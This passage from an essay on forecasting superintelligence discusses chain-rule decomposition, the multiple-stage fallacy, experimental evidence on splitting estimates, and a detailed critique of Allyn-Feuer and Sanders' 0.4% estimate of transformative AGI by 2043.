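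Another toy case shows how this would affect a calculation like Oscar's. Suppose that without pacing, TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving during 2027 and otherwise arrives from 2028 through 2031, with all dates within each period equally likely. Pacing causes either no delay or a 16-month delay, so the average delay is eight months if each is equally likely. The last column keeps that average but makes the chance of a delay 30% on the 2027 timeline and 70% on the later one.

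| Deadline | No pacing | Delay equally likely on both timelines | Delay likelier on the slow timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 88% | 79% | 76% |

If pacing is less likely on fast timelines, a calculation that ignores this dependence underestimates the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. It overestimates the chance by the end of 2030, though by a smaller amount. With the later deadline, developers on the fast timeline would finish in time even after a 16-month delay, so delays cause more misses when more of them fall on the slow timeline. A forecaster therefore can't correct for dependence by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

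Extra time matters less if the approach of superintelligence itself triggers the interruption. Under Plan A, for example, the pause comes when AI reaches the level of top experts (TED-AI), whether that happens in 2028 or 2035. Such a pause has some chance of happening at each milestone rather than in each year, so fast progress avoids it only if developers finish before governments respond. A government that needs a year to act after TED-AI arrives can still prevent superintelligence if the last step takes three years, but not if it takes six months.

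### Feasibility and the incentive to race

Feasibility may also affect interruption, because countries race harder for something they are sure they can build. Roussel and colleagues model this with a number, σ (sigma), that they call technological uncertainty. Chance matters more when σ is high, whereas the more capable country almost always wins when σ is low, so a country that races then gains a large advantage over one that pauses.

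The earlier thresholds for two equally capable countries apply when σ = 0.1. In that case, pausing is the better choice if the harm from a catastrophe, C, is above about 1.6 when the rival pauses, or 8.9 when it races. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing helps less. Against a rival that pauses, racing now raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 68%, rather than to 82%, while the risk of losing control after a win stays at 15%.

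Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. Their model doesn't establish this, because one of the two countries always wins, so superintelligence never turns out to be impossible. σ measures uncertainty about who will win. If the model gave superintelligence some chance of being impossible, and racing towards an impossible goal cost nothing, the thresholds wouldn't change, because both choices would be equally good if it were impossible. The conclusion is still plausible because racing costs a great deal of money, and a government that doubts it will get anything in return has less reason to pay.

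Greater certainty that superintelligence is feasible could also make governments more cautious. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to negotiate a treaty about it. The mathematical results of 2026 should have made it seem more feasible to officials in Washington and Beijing. They could respond by spending more on the race or by taking the dangers more seriously, and Roussel and colleagues expect perceived danger to make a moratorium more likely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments see the main danger as a rival's victory or as the technology itself.

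The link between feasibility and interruption affects the forecast much less than the link between completion and interruption. The forecaster needs the probability that work is not interrupted, given that superintelligence is feasible. If she puts feasibility at 0.95 and non-interruption overall at 0.8, this conditional probability must lie between 0.79 and 0.84, however strongly the two are connected, because the infeasible cases make up only 5% of the total. If she puts feasibility at 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

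## Errors that splitting a forecast invites

A forecaster can get all of this arithmetic right and still go wrong, because people who estimate an event in parts often reach a different answer from the one they would give for the whole. Michael Nielsen's chain from 2011 is a simple example. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* splits the singularity into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
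- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

C can't happen without B, or B without A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Nielsen asks what range a reasonable person could accept for each term. He allows 0.1 to 0.9 for A, the same for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. He considers both results extreme, since each requires someone to be as sceptical or as enthusiastic as possible about every step. Narrower ranges, for a more moderate person, give roughly 1% to 50%.

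An anonymous commenter objected that adding steps would lower the final probability. For example, a forecaster could add a step between B and C in which the machines care about humanity at all, rather than retreating into their own virtual worlds. If the forecaster assigns 0.2 to 0.9 to both that step and the one after it, the range for C given B becomes 0.04 to 0.81, without any new evidence about machines. Nielsen replied that an extra step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to that of the step they replace.

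Nielsen is right about the mathematics, because someone who gives C a 50% chance after B, and then splits that step in two, has to choose figures that multiply to 0.5, such as 0.8 and 0.625. The commenter is also right about the procedure. If every step gets a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the answer depends on how many steps the forecaster lists. With eight steps, even a forecaster who gave each one the maximum would reach only 43%. Someone who knows nothing about the steps and gives each one 50% would give the event a 50% chance if it had one step and 0.1% if it had ten, and so would be nearly certain that the ten-step event won't happen.

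The commenter then wrote out a longer chain that included a software design capable of human-level intelligence, hardware that could run it, and someone with the permission and motivation to combine them. Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of the steps after the software design. They implied that once people had invented a working design, there was a 99% chance they would never use it. He thought no reasonable person could believe that, so some of the probabilities had to be too low. The commenter replied that people had made the same complaint about Nielsen's essay. The two never agreed, but Nielsen's test can be applied to any chain, including his own.

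### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them into a small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

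Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, because events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in 50. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably estimated Trump's chances in the later stages as they looked in August, without imagining how differently he would see Trump after four victories.

Using the first stage's probability for every stage can make a forecast much too low. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages, and a forecaster is 90% sure that his support is a fad, which would give him a 40% chance at each stage. She gives a 10% chance that his support is solid, which would give him a 90% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is then 45%, and using 45% for all six gives a 0.8% chance of passing them all. But if he wins the first four, the chance that his support is solid rises to 74%, and his chance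 at the fifth is 77%. The correct probability of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times as high.

Knowing the rule doesn't fully protect a forecaster, because imagining a surprise tends to change people's minds less than experiencing one. A sceptic might give a SAR only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To estimate the chance of the next step, to superintelligence, she has to imagine that a SAR has arrived and that her view of AI was badly wrong. If the doubts behind that 10% still lower her estimate of the next step by as much as before, she has counted them twice.

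Yudkowsky also warns that people treat a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of learning to learn on the job and, if it does, an 80% chance of automating AI research. Multiplying these gives 40%. But AI might automate research without that ability. If it has a 30% chance of doing so when it can't learn on the job, the total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%.

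The remaining problem is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities, which matters more as the list of steps gets longer.

| Probability given to each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A forecaster has to give each of ten steps about 99% to end at 90%. Few people are comfortable giving probabilities that high, especially if they have read about overconfidence. The markets' 74% for Trump implied something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash from a pundit. But someone who cautiously gives each of ten steps 80% has implied an 89% chance that the event won't happen. Anyone who wants a low answer also has a reason to add steps.

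Another commenter on Nielsen's essay pointed out that a consistent bias accumulates across steps, while random errors tend to cancel. If a forecaster sets each of ten steps 5% too low, the product is 40% too low. If her errors are about 5% but equally likely to be too high or too low, the product is typically wrong by only about 16%. A bias builds up much less over three factors than over the ten used by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, though a forecaster can lose that advantage by splitting each factor again.

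### Whether it deserves the name

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in stages. He cited as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case a blog post estimating the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Its author, Jeff Kaufman, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, as he had explained in a footnote. He had omitted other routes to revival because he thought them far less likely, such as reviving the frozen body itself, which he gave a chance below 0.1%. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough.

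Kaufman conceded some of the criticism. His original version had so many catch-all categories that they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons" alone, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprises. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why this is especially hard with about 30 steps. If all the early steps went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would improve the odds for most of the later steps. A forecaster would have to look for explanations like this at every step.

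Kaufman defended the method, arguing that it helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. Businesses also use it when they estimate the share of website visitors who will click on an offer, the share of those who will sign up, and the share of those who will pay. This works fairly well, but a business can measure each rate on thousands of visitors, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. That is only one person's memory, but Yudkowsky had offered just two examples of the method failing, one of them disputed, and Kaufman reasonably asked for more.

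Yudkowsky's list of mistakes is more useful than his advice to give up the method. "Fallacy" is a poor name for it, because the rule for multiplying the probabilities is always true and the mistakes are in the numbers people put into it. Estimating the whole probability directly doesn't remove those mistakes, because the forecaster still has to allow for the same obstacles, and nobody else can see how she did it.

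### Listing many alternatives

The opposite error comes from listing many ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. That falls to 40% if the true chance of each is 5%, and to 18% if it is 2%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go as low as 2% can therefore make almost anything look likely by listing enough routes.

Laboratory evidence suggests that listing cases changes people's probability judgments even when they do no arithmetic. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more probable when a description lists its component cases, and less probable when it lists the cases of the alternative. People give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", though the two descriptions cover the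 same deaths. Doctors made the same mistake when judging a hypothetical patient.

One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was clearly not a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many of 1,000 futures something happens.

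Listing four ways to build superintelligence will probably raise a forecaster's estimate of feasibility, and with it her overall forecast. Describing an interruption as "a war, a pandemic, a depression, a treaty or anything else" will probably lower the forecast, because an interruption will seem more likely than if she had used the single word. The experiments don't establish which description gives the better answer, since a short one may make people forget real possibilities and a long one may make them overrate trivial ones. The forecaster can at least describe success and failure in similar detail, so that her answer doesn't depend on which list is longer.

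### Experiments on splitting

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports an experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The researchers randomly assigned them to estimate either each quantity directly or several parts, which were then multiplied. The table gives the factor by which a typical answer was too high or too low, so 1 would be perfect.

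| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world each year | 46 | 7 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in the US each year | 17 | 10 |
| US car accidents each year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in the US each year | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 8 | 11 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
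| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 5 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved five of the first six estimates, for which the correct answers are in the millions or billions. MacGregor and Armstrong describe this as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they subtracted one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a typical improvement of three- or fourfold, which is still large. Splitting worsened three of the other four estimates, for which the correct answers are all below 5,000.

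MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when the whole is very hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't all go the same way. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole. The third condition matters because errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with three parts it is 73% too high. Someone who is generally excited about AI could easily err in the same direction on all three factors.

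Splitting an estimate into parts didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who split the estimate expected 33%, and 9% were.

These results concern quantities, so they apply only loosely to probabilities. A direct estimate of the number of car accidents can be 93 times too low, but a 27% chance of superintelligence can't be four times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Splitting helped most with numbers too large for people to judge intuitively, so it may help more with a probability of one in 10,000 than with one near 30%.

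Evidence from longer-term data is more encouraging. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series such as airline revenues and highway safety records into parts with different causes, and made 800 forecasts up to ten periods ahead. For nine series that at least partly met their conditions for splitting, the typical error fell by more than half. For three that didn't, splitting made little difference. A three-factor forecast resembles the successful cases in that its parts have different causes, since engineering mostly drives completion while politics and accidents drive interruption. But no superintelligence has been built before, so the forecast has no series of past cases to extrapolate.

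Researchers have also asked AI systems to split their forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, using four language models and 100 questions about events up to the end of 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

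The models scored between about 0.21 and 0.23. Asking them to break the event into parts made the score 0.007 worse, and asking for a step-by-step rough calculation made it 0.008 worse, but both changes were small enough to be chance. Asking them to reason with Bayes' rule made it 0.030 worse, which removed most of their advantage over always saying 50%, and moved their forecasts further from 50%. Asking for base rates seemed to help slightly, though only in the simpler of two statistical analyses.

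All these models are old, and the questions were mostly about the near future, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows that a step-by-step procedure can make forecasts worse, at least when the forecaster is poor at the individual steps.

### Skill at conditional forecasts

Two of the three factors are conditional probabilities, so the method depends on skill at estimating them. In a second experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, instructions written by superforecasters required the model to list two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then make a final forecast. These instructions made the Brier score 0.023 worse, the only clearly significant effect among the 18 sets of instructions.

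AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, and the best now probably match elite human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them, apparently because it didn't fully understand the idea. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

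Researchers can also check conditional forecasts against the chain rule before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked AI systems separately for the probability of one event, the probability of a second given the first, and the probability of both. A system that answers 60%, 50% and 40% has broken the rule, because the probability of both should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Systems that broke the rule more badly also tended to forecast less accurately, with a correlation above 0.9.

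Paleka and colleagues built a system that forces its forecasts to agree, but this didn't make them more accurate, probably because a conflict between forecasts doesn't show which number is wrong. In the example, the system could remove the conflict by lowering the 40% to 30%, raising the 50% to 67%, or changing all three numbers. Someone whose product disagrees with her direct estimate has the same problem. She needs to find the wrong number, and averaging the two answers won't identify it.

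It is also hard to measure how well people make conditional forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast whose condition never comes true. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in that case, which is one reason they have been slow to offer conditional questions. A three-factor forecast relies on this hard-to-measure skill, and it also requires predicting AI progress, which good forecasters have done poorly.

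Forecasters can also confuse a conditional probability with the effect of an action. If the Democrats win an election, a weak economy may be more likely the following year, but only because a weak economy helped them win. Similarly, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 given a treaty differs from the chance if someone could impose a treaty on the world as it is, because treaties are more likely in worlds where AI is already advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters need the conditional probability to apply the chain rule, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs an estimate of the effect of signing.

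To find out whether AI can tell these apart, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and replay it many times to see what happens. Nobody can do this with real treaties, so the game will show whether an AI understands the distinction but not whether its forecasts about treaties are right.

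### Checks to run

A forecaster can catch many of these errors by merging neighbouring steps and estimating the result afresh. The previous section's forecast for the end of 2030 multiplied 94% for feasibility, 34.7% for finishing on time after allowing for deliberate delays, and 84% for avoiding a miss because of war, disease or an economic shock. The last two figures multiply to 29%. To check that result, the forecaster can directly estimate how likely developers are to finish by then if superintelligence is feasible, allowing for both deliberate delays and outside shocks. If she feels sure the answer is about 45%, either she was too pessimistic about one of the steps or she forgot the obstacles when she made the combined estimate.

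Estimating the overall probability before splitting it also helps, because once she has seen the product of the three factors she will find it hard to ignore. Suppose her overall estimate was 50% and the product is 27%. With the other two figures unchanged, she would need a 63% chance of finishing on time to reach 50%. If she can't defend 63%, she should lower her original estimate, and if 63% seems reasonable, she should recheck how she reached 34.7% for that factor.

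Varying one input at a time then shows which estimates deserve the most work.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 85% to 99% | 25% to 29% |
| Avoiding a miss from war, disease or economic shocks | 75% to 92% | 24% to 30% |
| Deliberate delay | A certain one-year delay to none | 23% to 32% |
| Superintelligence within one, two and three years of SAR | 10%, 20% and 30% to 60%, 80% and 90% | 11% to 40% |

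Another week spent on feasibility could hardly change the 27% forecast, while better evidence about what follows SAR could lower it to 11% or raise it to 40%. The ranges are also judgements, so she should set each one to span the values she finds believable rather than move every input by the same amount.

The inputs can affect one another, so she should also try the combinations of values that seem most likely to occur together. If very fast progress after SAR would alarm governments into a one-year delay, the top of the last range falls from 40% to 35%.

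## A published estimate reworked: transformative AGI by 2043

A forecaster can also run these checks on somebody else's forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance. Their estimate is a good one to check because they published every factor and then defended the numbers in an online discussion. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who trained as a semiconductor physicist, was a research engineer at OpenAI. Despite their low estimate, they expected "stunning advancements" by 2043.

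Their figure is so low partly because they define transformative AGI very strictly. By 2043, AI has to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. That includes physical work such as roofing and nursing, which requires cheap robots. There must also be enough chips and electricity to run an enormous number of AI workers. A superintelligent system in one company's data centre would not count. Sanders wrote in the discussion that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI.

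### Ten factors in three groups

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Completion |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Completion |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Completion |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | Completion |
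| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Completion |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% | Non-interruption |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | Non-interruption |
| War does not derail the work | 70% | Non-interruption |
| Pandemics do not derail the work | 90% | Non-interruption |
| Severe depressions do not derail the work | 95% | Non-interruption |

The first five multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%. No step asks whether transformative AGI is possible at all, and the authors put it at 41% by 2100, so they seem to take feasibility more or less for granted. With feasibility at 1, the three-factor version is

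1 × 0.011 × 0.38 = 0.004

The forecast is low mainly because the work is unlikely to be finished in time. If nothing could interrupt it, the forecast would rise only to 1.1%. Someone who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimate the risk of a war over Taiwan could remove the war factor and still get a forecast below 1%.

Interruption comes last here, unlike in the order used so far. The chain rule allows either order, but the order affects what the 38% means. Here it is the chance that nothing delays the work past 2043, given that the technical steps would otherwise succeed in time.

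Davidson's method deliberately ignores how good AI has become. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 67 years of failure since 1956, it gives a chance of AGI in the 20 years to 2043 of 20/386, or 5.2%. Davidson's AGI has to match human costs but needs no robots or mass production. Removing those two steps from the 2023 estimate raises its completion figure from 1.1% to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16, or 3.8%. The 2023 estimate, which came from a detailed study of AI at the time, is then slightly lower than Davidson's.

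### How they reached 16% for running costs

The lowest factor depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate about a million arithmetic operations each time a synapse (a connection between two neurons) fires, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain.

A rough version of the calculation starts with Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, which did about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost a few dollars an hour to rent. At that price, $25 an hour bought roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times too few to match the brain. The paper considers a future chip 100 times as cost-effective as the H100. At the upper estimate for the brain, that chip would still fall short by a factor of 1,000, so software would have to do the same work with a thousandth of the brain's computation. The paper gives an improvement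 that large about a 20% chance. It repeats the calculation over a wide range of possible requirements and gets an average of 16%.

The answer is sensitive to the figure for the brain. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower it somewhat, perhaps because a synapse carries less information than its maximum firing rate suggests. Lowering the figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

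Christiano, who made the most detailed criticisms in the discussion, was more sceptical of this step than of any other. He argued that computers already matched people on a range of visual tasks, though if a brain does that much computation, reproducing its visual system should take millions of times more than anyone had used. By the same conversion, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, fewer than a snail has.

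Sanders replied that he and his co-author believed nothing of the kind about GPT-3, and that AI was already far better than brains at some tasks. That answers the charge of absurdity, but if software beats biology by several orders of magnitude on the tasks where people can compare them, 20% looks low for a thousandfold advantage in general. The best defence of the 20% is probably that the bar covers nearly all work, so the hardest jobs determine how much computation is needed. A good manager's work might take a computer far more computation than vision does.

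Christiano also tried a check based on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each operation erases 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations a second need about 5 watts, a large share of the brain's power, and 10²¹ need 48 watts, more than the brain uses. Sanders, who had studied the limit for his doctorate, doubted that an operation has to erase 16 bits and thought the limit mattered less than people suppose. The check is therefore inconclusive, but it suggests that the top of the range is hard to defend.

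### Whether ten factors guarantee a low answer

The paper addresses in advance the complaint that its framework is rigged. It says that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and lists two errors that would make its own method unfair: ignoring alternative routes to the same outcome, and using probabilities that do not really assume the earlier steps succeeded.

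They answered the objection about routes by saying that their steps are generic. For example, "We invent the algorithms" does not specify which algorithms. Their only firm technical commitment was that any transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories, which seems a safe assumption. They answered the objection about conditioning by pointing to places where assuming success had changed their numbers. In a world close to AGI, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built far faster than otherwise, but they also expected more war and more regulation.

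They then applied the same framework to 2100 and got about 41%. For ten factors to multiply to 41%, they have to average about 91%, compared with 58% in the 2043 version. (These are geometric means, the right kind of average for numbers that are multiplied.) So using ten factors doesn't necessarily produce a tiny probability, and they were willing to use high probabilities when they thought the evidence allowed it.

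This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the estimate merely for having ten steps, as one commenter did by citing the multiple-stage fallacy. A small bias in every factor couldn't explain the low estimate either. If each factor were a tenth too low, correcting them all would raise the estimate from 0.4% to only about 1.1%. The factors would have to average 79% for the estimate to reach 10%.

However, the 2100 version doesn't show that the steps are separate or necessary. With 77 years available, almost every technical step becomes likely, so dividing the problem poorly would barely distort the estimate. It would distort the estimate much more with a near deadline, when each step is uncertain. Sanders also guessed "without much thought" that the figure for 2053 might be 3%. On that guess, ten extra years would multiply the chance by about seven, so the 2043 estimate is mostly a claim about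 timing, and a moderate speed-up in AI research could overturn it.

### What each number is a probability of

Christiano's first objection was that he couldn't tell what the 60% for algorithms meant. If it meant algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power, it seemed too low, since he thought the algorithms of 2023 might already be enough. If it meant ones that would work with a realistic amount, it overlapped with the step about running costs.

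Sanders explained that the first step's probability was the chance of having algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But the second step covers learning time and the third covers computation. A forecaster could use the three numbers consistently by defining "realistic" loosely in the first step and assigning the later steps high probabilities if the first succeeds. However, the 40% and 16% assigned to those steps look more like estimates made without assuming that the first had succeeded.

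The paper's use of self-driving cars has a similar problem. It treats their slow progress as a reason to doubt that the algorithms will arrive, and again as a reason to doubt that AI will learn quickly from the real world. Christiano pointed out that the paper's own estimate of the brain's computing power already explains the slow progress. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, a car needs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, even with software a thousand times as efficient as the brain. He thought existing cars had about 10¹⁴. On the paper's assumptions, the cars were bound to struggle for lack of computing power, so their slow progress is weak evidence for either doubt.

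Christiano also objects that some steps can compensate for one another. Suppose a team's score is the sum of five players' scores, and each player is equally likely to score above or below their own average. The team has a 50% chance of beating its average, but the chance that all five players beat theirs is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Estimating the team's chance by requiring every player to beat their average would therefore be far too pessimistic.

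Sanders replied that the estimate used conditional probabilities. This doesn't answer the objection, because careful conditioning gives the right probability that all five players do well, but the team can win even if some don't. His reply about running costs was better. The estimate does account for good software making up for mediocre chips, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism on that point.

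The probability of one step also depends on how earlier steps are met. If AI costs $25 an hour, running the equivalent of 100 million people around the clock would cost $22 trillion a year, around a fifth of the world's output. Chip production would have to grow enormously, and the 46% estimate for chips and power might be too high. At 25 cents an hour, the same workforce would cost $219 billion a year, and the step would be fairly easy. The right estimate for this step is an average over all prices below $25, including the very low ones. The robot step is similar, because a clever enough AI could do useful work with a clumsy body, whereas a less capable one would need a better body than anyone has built.

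Christiano had a related complaint about the derailment factors. The 70% for war looked to him like an adjustment for something that lengthens timelines, and the list had no matching entries for things that shorten them. Sanders clarified that the 70% was the chance that war does not delay the work past 2043, which is a proper probability. The complaint about asymmetry still has some merit. Another commenter thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, for instance by prompting governments to invest. But removing all five derailment factors would raise the forecast to only 1.1%, so this dispute matters much less than the ones about software.

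### AI that speeds up its own development

Christiano and Sanders agreed that they differed most on how much AI would accelerate AI research. Christiano argued that AI needn't master physical work first. Human researchers become useful after about 20 years of experience, and an AI that ran ten times as fast could get the same experience in two years, even without learning in parallel. It could then help solve the remaining problems, including robotics.

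Sanders said the estimate already assumed some acceleration, but he expected less of it. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, and he reasoned that automating half their work would make them as productive as 800, a welcome but not revolutionary gain. He also suggested treating AI research as an equal mix of labour and capital, where capital is mainly computing power. If labour becomes four times as productive and capital stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of two, the square root of four. He doubted that even a superhuman AI would replace semiconductor chips within 15 years.

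Sanders's formula has held up better than his expectations. Cotra used nearly the same formula to interpret METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. So a boost of about the size Sanders called unremarkable seems to have arrived within three and a half years of the paper, with 17 years left before 2043 for further boosts. Christiano's position on the point both men thought mattered most looks considerably stronger than it did in 2023.

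### The technical steps after 2026

Algorithms are the easiest factor to revise. Even in 2023, the paper called forecasts above 60% "completely reasonable". Since then, Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and AI has taken over much of the coding at AI companies, so 90% seems defensible. The remaining doubt is mostly about tasks that give slow or ambiguous feedback.

That doubt applies equally to the second step, fast learning, where the evidence is more mixed. Christiano had argued that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn. If a task lasts an hour and requires 10,000 rounds of practice, with many copies practising in each round, learning it takes a little over a year. Sanders accepted this for tasks that a computer can simulate, such as the board game Go, but expected real-world interaction to be the bottleneck. He struggled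 to imagine an AI becoming an excellent swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children. He also noted that if AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left to train it for nearly every job.

Progress since then has largely followed this division. Mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, have advanced fastest. Self-driving cars, Sanders's main example of slow learning, now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only after many years and a great deal of real driving. Christiano had expected 10 to 20 cities to have such taxis by mid-2023, when at most one did. He then put the chance of cars that drive as well as people within ten years at about 80%.

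An earlier date for AGI also leaves more time for learning before 2043, even if learning gets no faster. An AI that exists in 2030 has 13 years to learn to teach swimming, and it can do at least some of that training in simulation. Raising the factor from 40% to 60% seems reasonable, though anyone who shares Tadepalli's doubts about fields outside AI research might keep it at 40%.

The rate at which algorithms improve is probably a better guide to running costs than the brain is. At the threefold yearly rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 100,000-fold improvement takes ten and a half years without better chips. If better chips provide a hundredfold improvement, algorithms need to provide only the remaining thousandfold, which takes a little over six years, or twelve and a half at half the pace.

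The threefold figure describes training, and running costs may not fall at the same rate. It also describes abilities that AI already has, so the cost of automating a given job can't start falling this way until some AI can do that job at any price. Companies also often spend their savings on larger models, which keeps the best AI expensive even as last year's gets cheaper. Even so, 16% is hard to reconcile with a trend that would close the whole gap well before 2043. Someone who distrusts the trend, or thinks the hardest jobs need far more computation than the average one, might settle at about 50%.

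Robotics is less closely tied to progress in software. Sanders doubted that the robot bodies of 2023 could do most human jobs even with a human-level mind in control, because human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent senses. His evidence was that companies rarely employed people to operate robots remotely. Plenty of intelligent people would do this for a dollar an hour, so if robots lacked only minds, remotely operated ones should already have been common in warehouses and on building sites.

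This is a clever test, and anyone can repeat it as robots improve. But a remote operator has to cope with delayed images and almost no sense of touch, and an AI inside the robot would avoid the delay. Low demand also kept robots expensive, and a good AI controller would create demand. Still, better AI can't manufacture and maintain hundreds of millions of machines by itself. Raising the estimate from 60% to 70% allows for better control and faster engineering without assuming that factories can be built almost immediately.

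Investment in chips and power has exceeded what most people expected in 2023. But data centres are running late, TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced packaging, and the bond market weakened in late 2026. The original 46% was already based on much faster construction than in 2023, so the boom was partly expected. Falling running costs are a stronger reason to raise the factor, perhaps to 60%, because each tenfold fall cuts the number of chips required by the same proportion.

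### Political pressure and the other derailments

People talked much more about slowing AI in 2026 than in 2023, but this is only a weak reason to lower the 70% chance that regulation doesn't derail the work. The pauses that companies took lasted days or weeks, and the US president opposed a slowdown. Short pauses hardly matter against a 2043 deadline, and even the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would end in 2040. To derail the work, regulation would probably have to be a lasting treaty or ban, or else forbid companies to use AI workers widely. Limits on use are a separate risk because this forecast requires deployment.

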